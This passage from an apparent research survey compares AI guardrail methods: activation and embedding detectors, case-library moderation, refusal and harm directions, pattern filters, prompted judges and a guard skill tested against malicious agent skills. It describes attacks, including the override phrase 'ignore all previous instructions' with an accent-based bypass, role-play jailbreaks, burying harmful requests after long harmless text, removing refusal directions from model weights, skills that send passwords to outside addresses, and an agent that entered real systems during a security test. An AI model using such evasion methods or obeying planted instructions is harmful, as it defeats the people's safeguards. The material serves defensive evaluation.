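| Unsupported answers | Activations | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Unsupported answers | Fused | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

On short prompts, the method works on models Ronchetti chose himself, although its score of 0.78 on harmful content is modest. That score is consistent with the lower F1 for the safety domains implied by Mindgard's averages. On long prompts, the activation score is barely better than chance.

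Ronchetti gives three reasons. A model's activations shift as the prompt gets longer, so those for a long harmless prompt no longer resemble those for a short one. The embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens, which in HaluBench cuts off the question and answer in every input over 1,000 tokens. A single vector for the last token also has to summarise thousands of tokens, so one harmful sentence may barely change it.

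Length may not explain the whole decline on HaluBench. The short bank came from one of HaluBench's component datasets, while the longer test items include material from others, such as financial and medical questions. Ronchetti measured how closely the harmless test items resembled the bank's harmless examples. Medium-length items resembled them less than long ones did, but if length were the only cause, the long items should have been the least similar.

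He tried several repairs without training. One adds a second bank of 100 examples, all longer than 512 tokens, which the guardrail uses for prompts above 256 tokens. Another uses a larger embedding model that can read the whole prompt. A third scores the prompt at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores, so that a harmful passage in the middle counts. The table below shows how the AUROC changed on harmful prompts over 1,000 tokens. Each of the last two rows adds a repair to the row above.

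| Setup | Activations | Embedding | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Separate long bank | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Plus larger embedding model | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Plus scores every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Adding a second bank was the least demanding repair and gave the best fused result. It requires another 100 labelled examples per domain but adds no delay, because the guardrail only has to count the tokens and pick a bank. Mixing short and long examples in a single bank did nearly as well on long prompts (0.876) but gave worse results on short ones. Scoring every 256 tokens reuses activations that the model computes anyway, though the embedding model has to process each stretch of text separately.

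In every row, the embedding alone did at least as well as the full guardrail, so the 4-billion-parameter model added no measurable benefit on these long prompts. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up about 8 gigabytes, ten times as much as LeanGuard, the small trained encoder from Na's study.

The embedding did so well partly because the harmful prompts in Aegis are harmful throughout. Ronchetti found that the beginning, middle and end of the text were about equally useful for detecting harm, so reading only the first 256 tokens was enough. An attacker who puts the harmful request after two pages of harmless text would defeat that setup.

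None of the repairs worked for detecting unsupported answers about long passages, where the best AUROC was 0.607. Embeddings performed close to chance at every length, because a true and a false answer about the same passage have nearly the same topic and wording. The label depends on how the answer relates to the passage, and similarity to stored examples is a poor way to check that. The same problem could arise with agents, since a refund may be right for one order and wrong for another. Ronchetti recommends turning the embedding off for this task. His study didn't include a fine-tuned classifier, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better on the long prompts.

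### CaseLaw and its library of past decisions

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stored examples on a much larger scale and for a different task, moderating user posts on Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. Most of the team works at Xiaohongshu. The main test concerns posts that stir up hostility between men and women, much of it implied or sarcastic. Moderators sort these posts into four levels of risk.

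CaseLaw first uses a language model called NoteCap to turn each post's text, images, video frames and transcribed speech into a structured note. The note contains the most suspicious phrases word for word, the topic, the type of expression and a summary of the main claim. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters turns the note into a vector, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 that human moderators have labelled.

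Each case has its own similarity threshold and gets one vote if its similarity to the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. A case whose risk is only implied has a high threshold, so it counts only for posts very similar to it. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with three trained systems. The first was a 35-billion-parameter general model that they fine-tuned in full. The second was Class-RAG, a 2024 design that also retrieves labelled examples but passes them to a fine-tuned classifier instead of counting votes. The third was Llama Guard, with its harm categories mapped onto the four risk levels. They then added exemptions to the policy, such as one for people writing about missing a former partner. These exemptions changed the correct label of one post in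 five. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Policy | Risk level | CaseLaw | Class-RAG | Fine-tuned model | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Safe | 85.3 / 88.3 | 81.0 / 85.3 | 78.1 / 85.0 | 66.3 / 65.7 |
| Original | Low | 82.9 / 76.0 | 75.8 / 74.5 | 73.3 / 71.0 | 49.6 / 52.3 |
| Original | Medium | 84.8 / 81.0 | 78.5 / 76.3 | 76.3 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 56.7 |
| Original | High | 85.3 / 90.1 | 82.5 / 78.3 | 81.2 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 60.3 |
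| Revised | Safe | 86.8 / 88.0 | 68.2 / 69.3 | 66.7 / 67.5 | 61.0 / 59.5 |
| Revised | Low | 79.9 / 74.1 | 65.1 / 62.7 | 65.2 / 63.4 | 44.6 / 49.2 |
| Revised | Medium | 80.4 / 85.4 | 62.3 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 65.4 | 43.7 / 42.3 |
| Revised | High | 84.4 / 83.8 | 68.3 / 65.8 | 67.5 / 66.2 | 51.9 / 49.3 |

The results under the original policy are the better evidence about accuracy, because the fine-tuned model and CaseLaw could both use the same labelled posts. CaseLaw led in every row, by up to 13.9 points over the fine-tuned model. It still misclassified 11.7% of safe posts, which would cause many false alarms on a platform where most posts are harmless. Llama Guard's low scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, since Meta trained it on other kinds of harm.

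CaseLaw's lead was much larger after the policy change because its library received the new labels, about 8,000 of them if the changes fell evenly across the data. The fine-tuned model's steep drop suggests that it was still applying what it had learned under the old policy. The result shows that relabelling a library is a good way to update a system quickly, but not that voting would beat a classifier retrained on those 8,000 labels. Class-RAG also has an editable library, yet it fell slightly further than the fine-tuned model, perhaps because its trained classifier had also learned the old rules.

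A second test more closely resembles a guardrail for a language model. It uses CoPro, a public dataset of harmful prompts with harmless rewrites, which other researchers built for work on image generators.

| Category | CaseLaw | Class-RAG | Fine-tuned model | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 85.4 / 88.2 | 83.0 / 84.3 | 80.0 / 82.0 | 82.2 / 83.1 |
| Sexual | 91.0 / 92.3 | 87.8 / 87.0 | 84.7 / 83.2 | 88.1 / 87.0 |
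| Hate | 88.0 / 90.0 | 82.8 / 87.2 | 80.6 / 84.8 | 81.6 / 84.3 |
| Violence | 94.5 / 92.2 | 86.2 / 88.0 | 83.1 / 85.9 | 87.0 / 82.3 |
| Shocking | 91.2 / 87.0 | 84.2 / 77.4 | 81.7 / 74.1 | 82.6 / 84.5 |

CaseLaw leads again on CoPro, but by smaller margins, and Llama Guard does far better on these harms, which are closer to those it was trained on. The scores come from CoPro's validation set. Lu and colleagues used validation data to set each case's threshold for the RedNote posts, and if they did the same for CoPro, CaseLaw's scores would be somewhat inflated.

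Lu and colleagues call CaseLaw training-free, but it relies on NoteCap, which they trained on 100,000 annotated posts, about seven times the number of examples in the first Llama Guard dataset. The annotations described each post's content but not whether it broke the policy, so NoteCap can stay the same when the policy changes. CaseLaw needs no further training once NoteCap is trained, but a company without NoteCap would have to train it or find a substitute.

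NoteCap also accounts for much of CaseLaw's accuracy. On 2,000 posts, CaseLaw's precision for safe posts was 85.6% with NoteCap's notes, 73.0% with ordinary summaries and 66.0% with the raw text. Notes from a general model that follows NoteCap's instructions are a better substitute than summaries or raw text. With the best of three such models, GPT-6.1-sol, CaseLaw had 80.0% precision and 86.2% recall for safe posts on the validation set, compared with 85.3% and 89.0% with NoteCap. A version of CaseLaw that needs no training at all therefore seems possible, with precision and recall a few points lower. It would also be less consistent, because GPT-6.1-sol's notes varied enough between runs to change the five nearest cases for 11.6% of safe posts.

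The library also has to be large. CaseLaw's F1, averaged over the four levels, was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. The fine-tuned model's average F1, calculated from its precision and recall, was about 77, so CaseLaw needed between 5,000 and 20,000 cases to match it. kNNGuard works with 100 examples when the boundary is as clear as programming versus other topics, but a boundary that experienced moderators argue over evidently takes many more.

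Performance also depends on which cases are stored. When one label had eight times as many cases as another, F1 dropped to 69.3, and recall for the worst label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Near-duplicates had a similar effect, because a cluster of almost identical cases can outvote the rest. The method makes it easy to add every missed attack to the library, but a deployer who does so would gradually cause both problems.

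### Finding a direction for harmful intent

Stored examples can also be boiled down to a single vector. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for one direction in a model's activations that indicates harm. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. The simplest way to find the direction is to average the activations of 100 harmful prompts, subtract the average for 100 harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1:

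w = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / length of that difference

A new prompt's score is h · w, which measures how far its activations h point along w. This takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector. If the guardrail uses the activations of the model that will answer the prompt, it needs no second model and no extra pass. kNNGuard can't reuse those activations as easily when it puts its own instruction before the prompt, because the instruction changes them.

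The direction w depends on labelled examples. Methods without labels, such as measuring how unusual a prompt is compared with harmless ones, had an AUROC below 0.78 on every model and caught under 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The most accurate version of w is also optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The method changes no model weights, so a deployer can call it zero-training, but it amounts to fitting a very small classifier.

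Across 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, the optimised direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The simple difference of averages had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. Llorente-Saguer also ran WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on the same prompts. ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught 30% at the same false-positive rate. Na's comparison of LeanGuard with a reasoning guard had the same pattern.

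The comparison favours the direction in one respect. Llorente-Saguer fitted it on prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones, and the test included other prompts from both. The fine-tuned classifiers were not prepared this way. Such preparation can matter a lot, because AdvBench's prompts all end in a full stop and most of Alpaca's don't, so a program that checked only the punctuation could separate them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and added three other test sources, but subtler differences in style could remain. All the prompts were single, undisguised English messages, so the study doesn't measure how well the direction detects jailbreaks.

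Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are also a concern. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers trained on activations. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of harmful prompts from the classifiers' own data, they wrongly blocked between 79.6% and 100% of XSTest, the benchmark on which GLiGuard also did badly. The paper concludes that such scores detect broad risk but can't judge context by themselves. Llorente-Saguer's test also included 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but mixed them with ordinary ones and used a much stricter threshold. A direction could therefore work well for catching the most blatant 80% of harmful prompts but become unusable if the deployer tries to catch nearly all of them.

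Better examples may reduce false alarms. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reports that changes to the training sets of such classifiers cut false positives from 80–100% to near zero. If this result holds, the false alarms come largely from the choice of examples, and kNNGuard's example bank should include plenty of harmless questions about killing processes.

A direction is also specific to one model and one method of reading its activations. Llorente-Saguer derived one direction from the last token's activations and another from the largest value of each activation across all tokens. The two were 73 degrees apart, though both detected harm well. In the Gemma-3 family, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts when applied to the instruction-tuned version, while that version's own direction caught 75.1%. A deployer should refit the direction after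 every model update, which is quick if the labelled prompts are still available.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the term "training-free" more loosely. Its method checks a reply while the model is still writing it, by looking for internal features that are more active in unsafe text than in safe text. To find these features, it uses an existing safety classifier and a public sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into separate features. The deployer trains nothing, but the method depends on two earlier training runs made for closely related purposes.

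### Steering the model's output

A deployer can also use a direction to change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + a × w

The number a sets the strength of the steering. To suppress what the direction represents, the system instead subtracts the part of h that lies along w, giving h′ = h − (h · w)w. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the deployer turns it off.

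Llorente-Saguer reports that in 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. Others have since made the removal permanent by changing the weights of public models. Llorente-Saguer found that these altered models, though they no longer refuse harmful requests, still separate harmful from harmless prompts internally about as well as the originals, with an AUROC within 0.003 of theirs.

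In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used steering on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, which appear at different tokens. This suggests a guardrail that reads the harmfulness signal and adds the refusal direction only when that signal is high. SafeSwitch, a similar 2025 method that Ronchetti cites, steers a model away from unsafe output, but the classifier that reads the model's activations needs training.

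These experiments show that steering can cause and prevent refusals. They are weaker evidence that steering works as a guardrail, because judging that would require counting the attacks it stops and the harmless requests it disrupts. Steering also requires access to the model's activations while it runs. A team that rents its model as a managed service usually receives only text, so it can't steer the model or check its activations for harmful intent. The team could still run kNNGuard on a separate open model, but would have to keep that model in memory.

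## Reports on rules, programmed dialogue flows and prompted judges

A deployer with no labelled examples can still write rules for what a system should refuse. Ordinary software can apply these rules by searching for certain words or following a programmed dialogue flow, or a general language model can read the rules and decide whether a message breaks them. Ordinary software is faster, but no one can list every way to phrase a forbidden request.

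### Pattern filters

A pattern filter searches text for fixed phrases or regular expressions (regexes), formulas that each cover many variants of a phrase. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a filter for one pattern, "ignore all previous instructions". The filter checked a question about the capital of France in 12 milliseconds, and the log recorded no model calls and no tokens. It blocked a prompt containing the phrase, but let the same prompt through when "Ignore" was spelled "Ignóre".

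A second version has 35 patterns, which cover role-play, the names of known jailbreaks and demands to reveal the system prompt, among other things. In a short demonstration, it blocked all three obvious attacks but missed all four subtle ones, such as a "game" in which the model plays an AI with no filters. It also blocked four harmless questions, including one from a user who wanted to turn off a webcam filter.

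The patterns would cause other false alarms too. One matches any prompt containing "act as", so it would block a user who asked whether vinegar can act as a cleaning agent. Another would block a user who typed "show me the original message" to an email assistant.

Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) then tested the 35 patterns on public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. It compared them with a 200-million-parameter DeBERTa model that the security company Protect AI had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. Both ran on a laptop.

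| | 35 patterns | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| 95th-percentile time | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat describes the patterns as marginally better than a coin flip, which overstates their performance. The published figures imply that about 57% of the test prompts were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have been 57% accurate. NVIDIA recommends scoring a configuration by its policy compliance rate, the share of test interactions that fully comply with the policy. That rate also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items.

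In the hypothetical service with 1,000 harmful requests among 100,000, the patterns would catch 165 of the harmful requests and raise about 3,300 false alarms, while the classifier would catch 823 and raise about 2,300. The patterns are about 30 milliseconds faster per request, but that doesn't justify missing five out of six harmful requests.

Red Hat develops NeMo Guardrails with NVIDIA and sells it as part of OpenShift AI. Both guardrails run in that toolkit, so Red Hat has no obvious reason to favour either, although it did contribute the feature that runs the classifier. The more serious problem is that the patterns came from a tutorial, and a security team might write better ones. The classifier's score may also be too high if Protect AI trained it on any of the same public datasets. The test didn't include a general model prompted as a judge.

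Red Hat suggests running a few targeted patterns first and using the classifier for everything else. These 35 patterns would save almost no time that way, because they would flag about 3.5% of the invented service's requests and the classifier would still have to check the rest. Their false alarms would also add to the classifier's.

Patterns are more useful when the forbidden item has a fixed form, such as a payment card number or the address of a banned website. Tool calls often have a fixed form too. In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Help Net Security, 2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, describes a rule-based check on an agent's database queries. The check can let queries that only read data run automatically, require approval for queries that write data, and block destructive ones. The decision also depends on the agent's identity,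 the target and the sensitivity of the data. Assaraf says his team tests the check with disguised commands and several routes to the same forbidden result, but he gives no success rates.

### Validators and programmed flows

A schema validator checks whether a model's output has the required structure. For the refund agent, a schema could require an order number, an amount and a currency, and set a maximum amount. The validator would reject a non-numeric amount or one over the maximum, such as £50,000, but it would accept a £40 refund to the wrong customer unless another check looked up the order.

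*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes two ways to enforce a schema, neither of which makes the content true or safe. Guardrails AI, an open-source library, checks the output against declared rules and can repair it. Outlines, another library, rules out every token that would break the required format as the model generates text, so the finished output is certain to have valid syntax.

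NeMo Guardrails can also control the course of a conversation. Developers write "flows" in Colang, a small language NVIDIA created for this purpose. A flow specifies what the system should do next after a certain kind of request. For example, a bank could write a flow that always answers requests for investment advice with the same approved refusal.

The table shows how a hypothetical configuration for that bank processes a customer's message. If the message matches the investment flow, the system stops after step 4.

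| Step | What happens | Model call? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pattern filter checks the message | No |
| 2 | A self-check compares the message with the bank's policy | Yes |
| 3 | The toolkit decides whether the message belongs to a flow | Usually |
| 4 | If it does, the flow returns its fixed reply | No |
| 5 | If it doesn't, the main model writes a reply | Yes |
| 6 | A self-check compares the reply with the policy | Yes |
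| 7 | A pattern filter looks for account numbers in the reply | No |

A request for investment advice uses two model calls and gets a reply that the bank wrote in advance. An ordinary question uses four calls, three of them for guarding or routing. The bank can't be sure that the prewritten reply will be triggered, because a model first has to recognise "Is now a good time to buy gold?" as a request for investment advice. The self-checks also depend on a model's judgement, a limitation that AIMultiple notes in its review of the toolkit.

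Switching from rules to a trained classifier within NeMo Guardrails takes little work. Red Hat's tutorial replaces the patterns with DeBERTa in about a dozen lines of configuration, which name the model, the label to block and a threshold of 0.5. Red Hat (2026) also describes an "orchestrator" for a voice agent, a program that can pass text to both trained guardrail models and rule-based checks. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that many validators are themselves trained models and make mistakes.

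### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Putting a safety rule in the system prompt probably takes the least compute, because it adds a few tokens but no extra model call. The bank can write "Do not give investment advice" there, and the model will have the rule in its context for every message. The rule steers the model through words, whereas the methods in the previous section changed its activations.

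The instruction makes an acceptable reply more likely, but nothing checks whether the model followed it. It also gives no verdict, so the bank can't count how often the rule applied or adjust a threshold when it fails. A system prompt with the same safety instructions is therefore a natural baseline for a guard skill. Deployers can also use prompts to mark untrusted text with delimiters or repeat a reminder after it.

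Ramnauth and colleagues argue that prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording and can't guarantee compliance, especially over a long conversation. Their example is a mental-health agent told to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. The agent may follow the instruction after one alarming message but fail to follow it when the signs build up over several turns.

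Assaraf also argues that a system prompt can describe a boundary but can't enforce it. He cites an agent that entered three real systems during a security test, after a configuration error gave it internet access. The example supports his case for network isolation and restricted credentials better than his claim about system prompts, because the agent stopped once it recognised the mistake and so may not have been ignoring its instructions. Coralogix builds guardrails that sit outside the model, which gives Assaraf a commercial reason to prefer them.

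### Prompted judges

A prompted judge makes a separate decision about a message, reply or action. IBM's *Accelerators* prints a typical template, though for classifying the sentiment of a chatbot's reply. It states the task, lists the allowed answers, inserts the reply and asks for reasons followed by a verdict. A safety version for the bank might have these parts:

- **Policy:** The assistant may explain what a fund is. It must not recommend buying or selling one.
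- **Question:** Does the reply below break the policy?
- **Text:** "With rates this low, I'd move your savings into the bond fund."
- **Answer:** One sentence of reasons, then "allowed" or "violation".

The bank can change its policy by editing the first part. Asking for reasons takes extra tokens and may not improve the verdict, as Na found with trained guards.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) says that running a large reasoning model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. Platforms therefore tend to use small models for most posts and send the ambiguous ones to a large model.

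A judge can also be too strict or too lenient regardless of the policy text. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few messages as abusive, while Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. The models are old, but the finding is a good reason to test a judge on harmless messages before relying on it.

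A new type of model could make judges much cheaper. Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early users in September 2026, answers closed questions with probabilities rather than text. Deployers can't fine-tune it. According to PromptQL's *Jev vs ChatGPT for Classification, Routing and AI Agents*, they shape its answers by writing instructions and criteria, so in use it resembles a prompted judge. TypeSafe AI reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, 100,000 checks of 1,000 tokens each would cost $4.20.

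*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril and two co-authors, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on performance, cost and latency. Red Hat sells the guardrails, so independent tests are useful too.

In Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, an engineer tested Jev with about 22,500 calls for an estimated $2.19. On 130 shell commands, Jev's false-positive rate fell from 14.5% to 1.8% when the engineer split one vague question into several narrow ones and combined the answers in code. That is a good idea for any prompted judge, although the sample is so small that the improvement amounts to perhaps 7 to 14 commands.

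The engineer also tried Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. When only verdicts with a certainty of at least 0.90 counted, Jev decided 41.1% of the cases and got all of them right. Something else would have to decide the other 650 or so. The engineer didn't run a conventional classifier or an ordinary language model through the same procedure, so the test can't show how much of the accuracy came from Jev.

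The email-security company Abnormal AI made a broader comparison in *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, which tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. The largest general models scored highest overall, and Jev did well for its price. But when the company required 99% of alarms to be correct, most of the models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. LeanGuard had a similar weakness that its average score didn't show, although sorting email is a different task from guarding a chatbot.

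### Trained models against prompted judges

Two studies from 2026 compared prompted judges with small models trained for one company's policy. Both used synthetic training data, which removes much of the labelling work that makes training expensive. In both studies, the researchers were testing their own method for training guards.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) covers two systems at the bank JPMorgan Chase. A search engine for financial reports needed a guard against prompt injection, and a help chatbot for a cash-management product needed one against off-topic questions.

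Lakara and colleagues' method starts with real, harmless queries and a written definition of what the guard should block. One language model writes queries that the guard should block under that definition. A second model receives a real query and a synthetic one, guesses which is real, and explains why. A third step uses the explanations to rewrite the first model's prompt, so that the next batch is harder to tell from real queries. They generated 500 unsafe queries this way for the injection guard and 250 for the off-topic guard, and added equal numbers of real harmless ones. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on one modest GPU.

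The test queries were all real, and people labeled them. The prompt injection test had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, and the off-topic test had 154 safe and 46 unsafe. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The rows for a guard that marks everything safe are calculated from the class sizes.

| Task | Guard | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.92 | 0.95 |
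| Prompt injection | GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Prompt injection | Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Prompt injection | Marks everything safe | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Off-topic | Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Off-topic | GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Off-topic | Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Off-topic | Marks everything safe | 0.44 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, the untrained Gemma scores the same as a guard that marks everything safe, so a model this small seems useless as a prompted judge here. After training, it was much better than GPT-5.2 at detecting prompt injection, making about 29 mistakes to GPT-5.2's 128. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it caught most attacks but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless queries.

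The off-topic result is less impressive. Judging by its scores, the trained model caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and raised about 24 false alarms. GPT-5.2 apparently caught only about two. Such a capable model should be able to recognise an off-topic question, so the prompt may be at fault. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write GPT-5.2's prompts, to avoid favouring one side through careful wording. A deployer would normally read the mistakes and revise the prompt, but the study doesn't measure how much that would help.

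The results of training also depended heavily on the quality of the synthetic data. When Lakara and colleagues generated the unsafe queries in a single pass, without the rewriting loop, macro F1 fell to 0.86 for prompt injection and 0.45 for off-topic questions. The off-topic score was no better than that from prompting GPT-5.2.

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) made a similar comparison and reported stronger results for the prompted judges. They work at Plurai, whose method generates borderline examples of a policy and has several models debate each label. One model always defends the proposed label, and the example enters the training set only if every judge accepts it. If the judges disagree, the generator revises the example using their objections.

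The four tasks were to detect violations of a repeated-message rule, disclosures of employees' locations, plans that ignored their instructions, and breaches of a health policy. The table gives percentage accuracy on the human-curated test sets. GPT-4.1-nano appears both as a prompted judge and as a fine-tuned model.

| Task | Test items | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-5-mini, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, trained | Qwen 3B, trained |
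|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 158 | 90 | 94 | 52 | 96 | 92 |
| Privacy | 112 | 82 | 87 | 70 | 87 | 80 |
| Plans | 164 | 80 | 92 | 52 | 93 | 87 |
| Health | 200 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 89 | 79 |

Training raised GPT-4.1-nano's average from about 64% to 91%. The trained model's lead over the best prompted judge on each task was much smaller, at 2, 0, 1 and 4 points. On the repetition task, 2 points is about three conversations, and differences of that size could easily come from the choice of test items.

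Choosing the best judge for each task overstates how well prompting would work in practice, because a deployer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. GPT-5-mini was the best prompted judge on three tasks and did worse than GPT-4.1-nano on the fourth. It averaged 86.5%, between 4 and 5 points below the trained model. A deployer could use a few dozen labelled examples to find out which judge suits the policy, so prompting benefits from some labelled data even though it needs none for training.

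Mazza and Levi also tested the models on synthetic examples that people had checked. The trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 98% on synthetic plans, compared with 93% for GPT-5-mini and 58% for GPT-4.1. The team generated these examples in much the same way as the training data, so this test probably favours the trained models. Even the human-curated sets contain many items that the team added. The original benchmark had only 34 conversations for the repetition rule and 22 for the privacy rule.

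The clearer advantage of training in *BARRED* is that it makes a small model usable. The trained Qwen model has 3 billion parameters, which take about 6 gigabytes, and it matched the average accuracy of the prompted GPT-4.1. For a service with heavy traffic, that could justify the effort of generating data and training. A team with a few hundred requests a day, or a policy that changes every week, would gain less.

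### A judge that writes code

A general model can also turn a policy into code and let the code make the decision. *GuardAgent*, which its creators presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, works this way without training. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *GuardAgent*, describe a guard that checks another agent's actions in three steps:

1. A language model reads the safety request and writes a plan for checking the action.
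2. The model turns the plan into code. For both steps, the guard retrieves examples from a memory of earlier tasks and adds them to the prompt.
3. The guard runs the code, and the result determines whether the action may go ahead.

Suppose a hospital's policy lets nurses read vital signs but not billing records. The model would have to identify the user's role and the tables the agent requests, then write code that checks whether that role is permitted to read those tables. If the code is correct, it will deny a nurse access to billing records however persuasive the agent's explanation is. An ordinary prompted judge would have to assess that explanation each time.

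GuardAgent's accuracy was over 98% on a benchmark of access control for healthcare agents and 83% on a benchmark of safety policies for web agents. Xiang and colleagues created both benchmarks. The gap may be because access permissions are easier to express in code than rules about what a user may do on a website. The scores can't be compared with those in *Fence* or *BARRED*, because the tasks are different. But the scores show that a guard without training can apply some custom policies accurately, at least when the policy only requires comparing a few known facts.

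If the model misinterprets the policy, the code will contain the same mistake. For example, if the model omits the fact that billing records also appear in a summary table, the code will let the nurse open that table every time. The guard also uses a language model for planning and coding, so it takes more compute than a fixed rule. For a policy that rarely changes, a deployer could have a person review the generated code once and then keep it as an ordinary rule, which would need no further model calls.

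## An agent experiment with a guardrail written as a skill

A guard skill gives an agent the policy and relies on the agent to apply it, whereas prompted judges and GuardAgent check the agent from outside. Yang and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested a guard skill called SkillSonar in a paper published in September 2026. SkillSonar stopped most attacks in their main experiment but did much worse on one of two outside benchmarks.

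The attacks come from other skills. A user might install a skill for writing summaries without noticing that it also tells the agent to copy passwords. Inspecting skills before installation won't catch every harmful one, because some cause harm only when a particular task and set of files make the harmful step look useful. SkillSonar therefore has the agent check its actions while it works.

### How the agent checks an action

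Sensitive actions include running code, opening files, changing an outside account and sending data. Before each one, the agent compares the action with what the user asked for. It also considers the instructions in other loaded skills and what it has done so far. The agent gives the action a risk level, which determines the response.

| Level | Kind of action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | A routine step that the task clearly requires | Allow it |
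| R1 | A probably harmless step, such as editing one file the task concerns | Narrow it or state its scope, then proceed |
| R2 | A step with real risk, such as changing many files or sending data | Justify it against the task and reduce its scope; ask the user if it affects sensitive data, lasting state or an outside account |
| R3 | A step clearly outside the task, or one that fits a malicious pattern | Block it and finish the task a safer way |

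In an invented example, a user asks for a one-page summary of the meeting notes in a folder called "notes", and the agent has loaded a summary-writing skill. The agent proposes to read the files in that folder. This action is R1, so the agent says it will read only those files and then reads them.

The skill's next step is to "back up the workspace settings" by sending a file of passwords to a web address. A summary doesn't need passwords, and the user never mentioned that address, so this step is R3. The agent skips the upload and writes the summary from the notes. If the step had been to email the finished summary to the team, it would have been R2, and the agent would have asked the user first.

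This can fail if the skill has led the model to treat the upload as an ordinary backup, because the model may then rate the upload R0.

Yang also released a version of the guard from *SKILL Sonar* on ClawHub, a public registry of skills. It may differ from the version in the experiment, but it shows the general format. The package has 13 files and no program code. Its short SKILL.md only directs the agent to two sets of instructions, one for vetting a new skill and one for checking actions during a task. It also includes the line "Guards are advisory — user decides."

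### The test attacks

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SCOPE-R by having one agent attack another. They took 15 ordinary tasks from PinchBench, a set of agent tasks with automatic graders, and generated a helpful skill for each. An attack agent then edited the skill to cause one of 21 kinds of harm, and a second agent carried out the unchanged task with the edited skill. A judge model read the transcript. If the attack had failed, the judge explained why and the attack agent tried again.

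The team kept only the attacks that the judge confirmed had worked. This left 206 malicious instances, and the team added 43 harmless tasks. The 21 kinds of harm fall into six families. The team excluded two of these families, capability control and privacy, from the search that improved SkillSonar.

| Use | Attacks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the guard | 95, from four families | 11 |
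| Testing on familiar families | 52, from the same four families | 32, shared by both tests |
| Testing on unseen families | 59, from the two held-out families | 32, shared by both tests |

In the final test, a judge model decides from the transcript whether each attack succeeded, which gives the attack success rate (ASR). A grader also scores how well the agent did the user's original task, from 0 to 1. The paper calls this score utility.

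Human reviewers checked a sample of the final verdicts and agreed with 96% of the judge's "attack succeeded" verdicts and all of its "attack failed" verdicts, so the reported attack success rates are probably slightly too high. The judge used in building the dataset was less reliable. Reviewers rejected 12% of the successes they checked, so some attacks in SCOPE-R may never have fully worked.

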